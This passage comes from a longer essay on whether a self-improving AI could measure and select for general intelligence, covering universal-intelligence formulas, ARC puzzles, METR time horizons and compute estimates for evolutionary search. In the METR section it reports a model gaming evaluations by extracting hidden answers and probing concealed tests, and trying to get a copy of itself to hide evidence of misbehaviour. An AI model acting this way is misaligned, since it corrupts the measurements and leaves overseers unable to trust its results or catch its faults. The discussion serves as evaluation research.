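He says that his guess rests mostly on ignorance. He takes seriously the possibility that nothing much below human level could make progress on its own, because mice would probably do little better than chance at redesigning mice. This would rule out a weak seed AI, but it would not keep AI below the threshold, because human researchers could keep improving the system until it was about as good at computer science as they were.

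## Whether general intelligence can be measured well enough to select for it

Lenat judged Eurisko's results, but a seed AI working alone would need a fitness test it could run itself. According to Premise 4, this test must measure general intelligence, so the premise partly depends on whether a good enough measure exists.

### A formula for intelligence

The best-known formal measure comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and concluded in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

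An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice and change its guess.

The formula is

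Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
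- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so the measure cannot give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k goes from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. On average, agents that expect 10 score higher on the measure.

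The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score. Chess has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple learner that only kept a table of which actions had led to rewards would do better.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for how those environments are weighted. The weights do need a better defence if the measure is used to choose a successor, because a designer cares about the environments the successor will actually face, and these may not be the ones with short programs.

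No computer can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding K. To show that a program is the shortest one for an environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running when checked and could yet produce the right output, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish.

### Testing agents on random programs

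Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). A computer generates environments by choosing random symbols in a tiny programming language until it picks the symbol that ends the program. Each extra bit of length halves the chance of getting a particular program, so an ordinary average of an agent's scores already gives simple environments more weight, and nobody has to calculate K. By comparison, an earlier test had to run over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

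On each turn, the program takes the agent's action as input and produces a reward and an observation. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in one turn, which removes about 10% of them. It also reverses the sign of the rewards in half the environments, so an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

Legg and Veness compared several learning programs with an agent that acted at random. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. MC-AIXI approximates Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the best possible score but that no computer can run. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learned slowly, though the other agents kept their order. Someone using a short test to select agents might therefore have discarded the agent that did best in the long run.

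For a self-improving system, the most useful part of AIQ may be that it compares two versions on the same environments, so neither gets an easier set. Suppose each version's estimated score has a variance of 1, and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9 when the versions share environments. The variance of the difference between the scores is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, compared with 2 when the environments are separate. Testing on shared environments therefore needs only a tenth as many to reach the same precision.

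It is harder to establish whether a high score means greater intelligence. In a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect this was because the environments contained simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. Selecting for high scores on a test may not produce an AI researcher if people score no higher on it than a program that could never do AI research.

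### The choice of reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a set of instructions depends on the language. Any reference machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing machines changes this complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, though that is still enough to change which agent ranks first.

Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents have these scores:

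| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Weight on machine M | Weight on machine N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

On machine M, agent A's total is 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525, and agent B's is 0.4/2 + 0.9/4 + 0.9/8 = 0.5375, so B is more intelligent. On machine N, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.425, so A is more intelligent. The ranking reverses only because the maze's shortest program is one bit longer on N, which halves the maze's weight from 1/4 to 1/8.

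Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any program, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the highest possible. Conversely, a version of AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another.

One of their constructions uses an environment where pressing one button as the first action brings the maximum reward for ever, and pressing the other brings none. This environment would normally have little weight, but a machine chosen for the purpose can give it a weight of 0.999. Every agent that starts with the right button then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

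Leike and Hutter regard machines like this as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to choose the standard.

So the formula alone cannot settle which of two agents is more intelligent. A designer can still use it for selection by picking one machine and keeping it, much as Bakewell had to decide what he wanted in a sheep. The proofs also rely on machines chosen to give absurd results. When Legg and Veness made small changes to their own machine, such as allowing more symbols, the results stayed much the same, though they tried only one programming language.

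One suggestion is to make the reference machine resemble the real world instead, so that each kind of problem has roughly the weight it has in life. This would make the test more relevant but much harder to write, because its author would need to know a lot about the world and which problems matter in it. The author would not need to know how to build a mind that solves them.

### What proof cannot find

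If testing is unreliable, a designer might hope to prove that a new system is better. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) found a limit to this approach. He considered programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of ones and zeros. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Every program that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence fails completely on some sequence. One can build such a sequence by running the program and, at each step, writing down the digit it did not predict. This procedure is only slightly longer than the program, so a simple predictor always fails on some fairly simple sequence. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, a predictor must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits or more.

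Legg then showed that, beyond some value of n, no proof can identify these powerful predictors. Suppose a program goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then prints that predictor. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, this short program would have produced a predictor that no short program can produce. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg puts the limit at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of proof system and reference machine.

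He concludes that, past some point, people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. The same applies to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict the results of their actions.

This is a problem for a Gödel machine, which needs a proof before it will change itself, and for the view that understanding must come first. If understanding means having a short, complete recipe for predicting everything up to a high level of complexity, nobody could have it. But a designer could still use a much more modest theory of intelligence to judge which changes are likely to help.

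The result also has limited practical importance because the sequences that require complex predictors take an extremely long time to compute. Legg shows that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, although that predictor would be too slow to use. A machine that only has to deal with the physical world may never encounter a sequence that exceeds this limit.

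### One ability or many?

Giving an agent a single score makes most sense if intelligence is a single quantity. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether it is. Louis Thurstone listed seven primary mental abilities. Charles Spearman argued for one general factor, known as g, because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Legg and Hutter report that many psychologists now combine these views in a hierarchy, with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it.

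Evidence about people may not apply to machines. All human brains have much the same design, so people's abilities may vary together for reasons that don't hold for a machine. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could get a respectable IQ score by using a separate algorithm for each common type of question, yet be almost useless at anything else.

In *The Betterness Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that there is any general way to improve intelligence. He says it is very hard to improve many different abilities at once, except by removing an artificial restriction, such as taking someone off a drug that leaves them hardly able to think. Most theories that help, he says, do so over a narrow range. He compares the fear that a unified theory of intelligence would let one machine take over the world to a fear of a "grand unified theory of betterness".

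*Critique of Superintelligence*, a 2018 series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in several senses in his book *Superintelligence*. It said his case for an intelligence explosion relies on the most doubtful sense, in which intelligence is a single measurable quantity.

One reply to Hanson was that different kinds of thinking might share a mechanism, whereas a better car and a better cup of tea do not. Language models give this reply some support. As developers trained larger models on more text, the models improved at translation, arithmetic and programming together, without the developers needing a separate theory of each. The models' abilities are still uneven, but Hanson's rule seems too strong.

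A seed AI may not need a single scale of intelligence. If its successor is better at AI research, self-improvement can continue even if the successor is worse at writing poetry. Premise 4 is therefore too strong, because it requires a score that covers every kind of task.

Selection can also work with a rough score. Suppose a test picks the better of two versions only 60% of the time, and that each correct choice raises the system's ability by one point while each mistake lowers it by one. After 100 choices, the system will gain 20 points on average. Random errors like these slow improvement but don't stop it. A systematic error is more serious, because if a test favours something other than ability, further selection will produce more of that instead.

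### The ARC puzzles

In a 2019 paper, Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by giving a system enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from the old ones.

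His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid changing into another, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set and solved every puzzle between them. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved without training.

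ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles of earlier versions with short games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. It resembles what Legg and Hutter call a dynamic test, which measures how well someone learns during the test instead of what they know when it begins.

Machines have improved quickly on these tests. In *Claude Opus 5*, a July 2026 page, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the two people. On ARC-AGI-3, the best AI score was around 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

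GPT-6 Astra also received a score of 99.9% on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports both scores. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it remembers. The lower score comes from the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models, and the higher one comes from a harness that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. Anyone selecting models by their scores would need to know how much of the result came from the model and how much from the software around it.

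A harness can even contain most of the intelligence. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists two of ARC Prize's own entries on the public games. An AI agent that could use memory and run code scored 5.2%, while an entry with as much human intelligence as possible built into its harness scored 95.3%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* notes that entrants report such scores themselves and that the foundation rarely verifies them.

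Practice tests can also mislead. ARC Prize described a successful entry in its 2026 competition whose author found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the official score. The author had built components to propose several moves and choose between them, but all of these components were turned off in the highest-scoring run. A self-improving system could similarly add components that help in its own tests but not elsewhere.

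### Three scores for one model

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's ability by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) obtained three very different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The difficulty was cheating, by which METR means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. METR detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about tests it was not supposed to see.

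METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, this is close to the figure for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

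None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding faults in tests, which is a different ability. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems at software and research tasks, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. It also did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. People could therefore make a rough estimate when the score had failed, but they did so by weighing several kinds of evidence, which is harder to turn into an automatic fitness test.

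A search that counted cheating as success would select for it. If one candidate among thousands finds a fault in the test that gives it full marks, it will survive ahead of more capable candidates that solve the tasks as intended. Eurisko had a similar problem with H59, the heuristic that was credited with other heuristics' discoveries, and Lenat had to notice it himself.

### Judging candidates more able than the examiner

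The author of a test does not have to be able to pass it. One multiplication is enough to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the multiplication is still easy, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a person can use the rules of chess to determine which of two programs won a match, even if both programs play far better than that person.

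Random programs can also test agents on problems that the test's designers don't understand. Legg and Veness found many environments incomprehensible once the programs were about 30 symbols long, but the rewards those programs gave could still be used to rank the agents. An examiner's limited intelligence therefore does not by itself prevent it from recognising a more intelligent candidate.

Checking a result tends to be easier than producing it when a simple procedure can do the checking. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, time a program that is meant to run faster, or measure the loss of a newly trained network. It is much harder to check whether a research question was worth asking. An examiner would need good judgement about research or have to wait, perhaps for years, to see what the question led to.

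Tests with fixed questions also have a ceiling. Once every candidate gets nearly everything right, as the best models now do on ARC-AGI-1, the test can hardly rank them. So far, people have written the harder replacements. A system working alone would have to make its own harder tests, as POET did in a very limited way when it made new obstacle courses for its robots.

Checking becomes harder again if the candidate works against the people testing it, because a test that relies on catching cheating can't distinguish a candidate that never cheats from one that always hides it. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

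For a seed AI, the most relevant question is whether its successor is better at AI research. Some parts of this are quick to check, such as whether a new optimizer trains small networks well. But good research also depends on choosing problems and knowing when to abandon an idea, and the results of those choices appear only over a long project. The most direct test is to give each candidate such a project and compare what they produce, which means running every candidate for the whole project.

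## What it costs to search by running human-level agents

According to Premise 4, running so many candidates would take too much computation. Researchers usually measure computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Published estimates suggest that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure is a useful comparison because a company has actually paid for that much computation. Developers have probably used more for some models since then.

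Most published estimates are for the computing needed to repeat the evolution of human intelligence, which is a much larger job than improving a human-level agent.

### Counting the neurons of every animal

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reasoned that testing fitness would take most of the computation in artificial evolution, because testing a creature's intelligence probably means simulating its brain as it develops and learns. They therefore counted neurons instead of animals. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has about 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Other animals might raise this to 10²⁵.

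A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second it simulates, and an electrically realistic one takes about 1.2 million. The most detailed models take up to 10,000 times as much as the electrically realistic one. Models that treat groups of neurons as units might need only a thousandth as much per neuron as the simple one. Simulating a neuron could therefore take anywhere from 1 to about 10¹⁰ FLOP per simulated second.

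To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run all these neurons a billion times faster than in life. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, since 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴. The lower one looks like a slip, because 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ is 10³⁴. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so with the corrected figure the run would take at least 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, about 600 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4.

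Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar total in 2020. She was forecasting when developers could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six estimates of the computing required. One of them, the evolution anchor, adds up the computing done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt set out her inputs in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. She assumed that the average ancestor's nervous system performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, as a nematode worm's does, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, her rounded figure for a billion years, that makes 10⁴¹ FLOP. She expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement to about 10³⁶ FLOP by 2100.

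Human brains contribute very little to this total. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's estimate that all the people now alive do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the 10²⁵ she assigns to the tiny animals. There were no people for nearly all of the billion years. Almost all the computation therefore comes from running creatures far less intelligent than a mouse, and a designer would have little reason to run so many of them.

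Cotra treated the anchor as a soft upper limit and gave it a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

### Sunlight, molecules and DNA

Sempere objected that the anchor is not really an upper limit, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment. Ahuja and Schmidt compared several attempts to correct for this. Sempere's estimate would add from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which makes practically no difference to a total of 10⁴¹. Another critic proposed simulating every molecule on Earth, which would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

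Ege Erdil, a forecaster, avoided the question of what to simulate by starting from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. Landauer's principle gives the least energy any computer needs to erase one bit. At that limit, that energy could have powered about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replied that living things compute much less efficiently than physics allows. They assumed the efficiency of a human body instead and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 6 × 10⁴⁰ with the efficiency of a brain.

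One can also count how much DNA life has copied. The Earth has roughly 10³¹ cells with a million base pairs each. If each cell copies its DNA about every 10⁶ seconds, then over three billion years, or 10¹⁷ seconds, life has copied about 10⁴⁸ base pairs.

These totals range from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰, mainly because they count different things. Most of the sunlight, molecules and worms they count had little to do with selecting for intelligence, so none of the totals measures how hard it is to find a design for a mind.

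### Two hundred years of the world's energy

In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, calculates the energy used by artificial evolution as E = gpe, where g is the number of generations, p is the population size and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. In a typical experiment, researchers might simulate 100 robots, each with a controller of perhaps 100 artificial neurons, for 1,000 generations. A PC could do this in ten hours, using about 9,000 kilojoules.

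The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between its neurons, while a nematode has about 5,000. Winfield estimated that simulating and testing a creature as complex as a person would take 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times the energy needed for one as complex as a nematode. He thought this was probably still too low, because more complex creatures need longer tests.

His best-known estimate, in Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014), starts with 0.1 exajoules (10¹⁷ joules) for one human-equivalent test. He multiplies this by a million to account for the population, the generations, other species that would have to evolve at the same time, and failed runs, which gives 100,000 exajoules. People used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so the search would take nearly 200 years of the world's energy use at that rate.

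The figure of 0.1 exajoules seems to count the population and the generations twice. The PC's 9,000 kilojoules covers all 100,000 tests in the experiment, so a single test takes only 90 joules. Multiplying 9,000 kilojoules by 10¹⁰ gives almost exactly Winfield's 0.1 exajoules, which he then multiplies by another million. Starting from 90 joules instead gives a final total of 0.9 exajoules, or about 15 hours of the world's energy use in 2010. With his higher factor of 10¹², it is about two months. Longer tests and extra species could make up some of the difference, but the estimate of 200 years is not reliable.

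Winfield also estimated how much energy natural evolution used to produce people. His lower limit of about 8,000 exajoules covers only the direct ancestors of humans, from single cells onwards. His upper limit of 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules is all the energy that living things have captured by photosynthesis. He thought nobody could know where the true figure lies between these limits, because we can't work out which other species were necessary for humans to evolve.

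### Is it hopeless, and does anyone need to do it?

The AI researcher Eric Baum thought direct attempts to simulate evolution were "hopeless". His *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (2009) mentions an estimate that evolution ran through some 10⁴⁴ creatures, each interacting with the world. Even computers as powerful as a brain could not compete with that.

The record of evolved software supports his pessimism. In 2017, a genetic algorithm called AI Programmer took 5,700 generations to write a program that printed "hi", followed by some stray characters, and more than six million to write one that printed "I love all humans". As of 2018, nobody seems to have evolved a program from scratch, without human help, that would take an experienced programmer even an hour to write. Limited computing power may be one reason. Another is that most small changes to a working program break it,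 as Lenat found with Eurisko's control code, so a search has no series of small improvements to follow.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to repeat evolution to get its results. Shulman and Bostrom list many inefficiencies in natural selection. Most selection was for things other than intelligence, as when immune systems and parasites kept evolving in response to each other. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often favoured less intelligent animals. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could avoid all this and set a series of gradually harder tests. The engineer also wouldn't need to evolve the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, because computers run on electricity.

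Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, for all anyone knows, a well-designed search might need 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computation than natural evolution. That would reduce a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP to 3 × 10³⁶, 3 × 10³¹ or 3 × 10¹⁶. A single modern AI chip, which does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could finish the smallest of these in half a minute. Nobody expects it to be that easy, but with a range this wide, we can infer very little about the computation a well-designed search would need from the amount natural evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the reduction would be large enough to make artificial evolution practical.

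Baum also proposed using some of evolution's methods without repeating evolution itself. He wanted people to divide a problem into smaller ones, evolve a module for each, and use the modules as building blocks. He thought biology worked in a similar way. When a mutation changes the shape of a bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow towards where the body needs them, so the limb still works without a matching mutation for each. A fairly large share of mutations therefore have meaningful effects, such as giving a fly an extra pair of wings.

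So Baum's pessimism is justified for a search that starts with almost nothing and has to find a whole mind. A very weak seed AI is close to that position unless its makers have supplied good modules, but a seed AI near human level starts with a working design.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Evolution's success is encouraging evidence for a search only if that success was likely. Shulman and Bostrom consider two extremes. In one, evolution follows a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human intelligence on most planets with life. In the other, human-level intelligence needs such extraordinary luck that it appears on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who considers the question will live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, the existence of people may not show that intelligence is easy to evolve.

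If luck was important, most simulated runs would fail, and the totals above would have to include the failed runs. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate by Erdil that allowing for this could raise the totals by a factor of up to a million.

How much the selection effect matters depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them discovers that their room is among the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as though they were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so they should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, their existence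 also favours the outcome with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before they learn their room number, and the two equally likely afterwards.

Under the self-indication assumption, people should be almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because far more observers like them would exist if it evolved more easily. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little. The self-sampling assumption does not justify the same near-certainty, so they also look for details in the history of life that the selection effect cannot explain.

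Intelligence evolved in several branches of the animal tree. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee that it also evolved in octopuses or crows. Complex learning therefore probably wasn't a rare accident once nervous systems existed, although nervous systems themselves might have been.

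The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence did not depend on dozens of very improbable steps. Suppose it requires n "hard steps" in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then proportional to tⁿ. People appeared about 4.5 billion years into the roughly 5.6 billion that Earth will be habitable. With seven hard steps, only (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 21%, of planets that produce intelligent life would do so this early. With 50, it would be about 1 in 56,000. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

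This is the most relevant result for a system near human level, because it suggests that natural selection produced humans from apes mostly by ordinary means. But no animal has become more intelligent than humans, so evolution provides no direct evidence about how hard the next step would be.

### A search that starts with a human-level agent

None of these estimates covers a search that begins at human level, but a rough calculation is possible. It requires an estimate of the compute needed to run one agent. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. His main method gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's account of Cotra's forecast, uses 10¹⁶ for a human-level AI, assuming that engineers' designs are ten times less efficient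 than nature's.

Current AI systems may need less computation. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) it produces. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and produces 50 tokens a second needs about 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

Suppose that a search runs 1,000 agents in each generation, for 1,000 generations, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. Suppose also that it judges each agent on 30 years of experience, or about 10⁹ seconds. This is close to Cotra's lifetime anchor, which, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to her report, is the computation a brain does from birth to the age of 32. The total is

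1,000 × 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁰ FLOP,

or 2,000 times Grok 4's training. If an hour's test is enough, the total falls to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than 1% of Grok 4's training.

If a chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second rents for $3 an hour, the search with 30-year tests would cost about $800 billion, and the search with hour-long tests about $3 million. Both figures assume that the chips always run at full speed. In practice they might run at a third of that speed, so the true costs could be three times as high.

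Such a chip draws about 700 watts. A million tests of 30 years each would use about 0.7 exajoules, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is close to the 0.9 exajoules in the corrected version of Winfield's calculation, which is also for a million tests.

The total also doesn't include how long the search would take. If the agents ran at human speed, a thousand generations of 30 years each would take 30,000 years. Finishing in one year would take about 32 million chips running at full speed, with 32,000 working together on each agent, and it might not be possible to divide a single mind among that many chips. If each agent were tested for an hour instead, 1,000 chips could finish the search in six weeks.

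The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions. Unless otherwise noted, there are 1,000 agents and 1,000 generations, and each agent uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Assumptions | Total FLOP | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year tests | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times |
| One-year tests | 3 × 10²⁸ | 60 times |
| One-month tests | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 times |
| One-hour tests | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |
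| 30-year tests, agents at 10¹³ FLOP per second | 10²⁸ | 20 times |
| 30-year tests, agents at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 10³² | 200,000 times |
| 30-year tests, 100 agents and 100 generations | 10²⁸ | 20 times |
| 30-year tests, ten complete runs | 10³¹ | 20,000 times |
| One-hour tests, every agent trained from scratch at Grok 4's cost | 5 × 10³² | 1 million times |

### How prior knowledge lowers the cost

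The length of the test changes the total cost by a factor of nearly 300,000. A thirty-year test would make sense if each agent started as a newborn, but an agent with an adult's knowledge can begin work on a research problem at once. Testing agents on a month-long project would cost five times as much as training Grok 4, which is expensive but not impossible. The search could also use short tests to reject the worst candidates and save long projects for the rest, if the short tests are valid.

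The number of candidates the search would need is harder to estimate. The nearest natural example is the evolution of humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. Winfield assumes this took 400,000 generations of 15 years each and guesses that the population was 1,000. If each individual had run at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 15 years, they would have used about 2 × 10³² FLOP in total, nearly 400,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Deliberate selection might need fewer candidates, since natural selection had all the inefficiencies that Shulman and Bostrom describe, while Bakewell improved his sheep within one lifetime.

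An existing design also saves many generations. In the earlier example of a genetic algorithm, keeping the best tenth of the candidates supplied at most 3.3 bits per generation, or about 3,300 bits over 1,000 generations. Kurzweil estimated that the genome holds about 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, of information about the brain, which would take 60 million generations to select at that rate. Mixing genes can speed this up considerably, but the gap is still enormous. A search of 1,000 generations couldn't specify a brain from nothing, though 3,300 bits might be plenty to improve one that already worked.

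Know-how also reduces the number of attempts. If it raises the share of changes that are improvements from one in a million to one in a thousand, a system should expect to test about a thousand candidates to find an improvement, instead of a million. Even if each test lasted 30 years, a thousand tests would take 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute used to train Grok 4. Testing parts of a design separately can save more compute.

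The first system might not need the whole search, because a single improvement is enough to start. One generation of 1,000 agents takes a thousandth of the computation. The full thousand generations would be necessary only if useful changes were very rare or each was too small to detect.

Failed runs multiply the computation needed. If one run in ten succeeds, a designer should expect to need about ten runs for one success. A computer can reduce this waste by saving earlier versions and restarting from a promising one when a line of descent stalls, whereas natural selection could not bring back an extinct ancestor. Restarting would not help much if the original design were flawed, since every run would share the flaw.

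Training could take far more compute than testing. In the 30-year version of the example, each agent can learn while it is tested, as a person does, so 10²⁴ FLOP covers both. Today's models learn less efficiently, and Grok 4's training took 500 times that much. If each of a million candidates needed training on the same scale, the search would take a million times as much compute as training Grok 4, and shortening the tests would barely reduce the total.

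A system could avoid much of this by changing the software around a trained model, or by training the existing model a little more. Changes to the training method itself are harder to test without training a new model, but the system could try them on small models first. Suppose it tries a million changes on models that take 10²⁰ FLOP each to train, for a total of 10²⁶. It tries the best thousand again on models that take 10²³ each, which adds another 10²⁶, and then uses the best of these to train one model as large as Grok 4. The total is 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only 40% more than training the final model alone. This works only if the changes that help small models also help large ones. Celo2, the optimizer that learned from tiny pictures and then trained a large language model, shows that they sometimes do. But the early rounds would miss any abilities that appear only in large models.

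The price of computing will also continue to change. If it halved every two years, then in about 22 years a search that now costs 2,000 times as much as Grok 4's training would cost what that training costs today. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, reports John Crox's finding that she underestimated how fast effective compute would grow each year. Effective compute takes account of spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

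## What AI systems that improve AI do today

Existing systems that search for better AI keep their costs down in similar ways. They start with a trained language model, usually change the software around it instead of the model itself, and judge each change on tasks that a computer can score. These systems combine the model's existing programming skill with variation and selection.

### AlphaEvolve

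Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the system behind the faster matrix multiplication and chip circuits that Genewein and colleagues cite. It is essentially a genetic algorithm in which language models write the mutations. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to encryption software, explains the steps:

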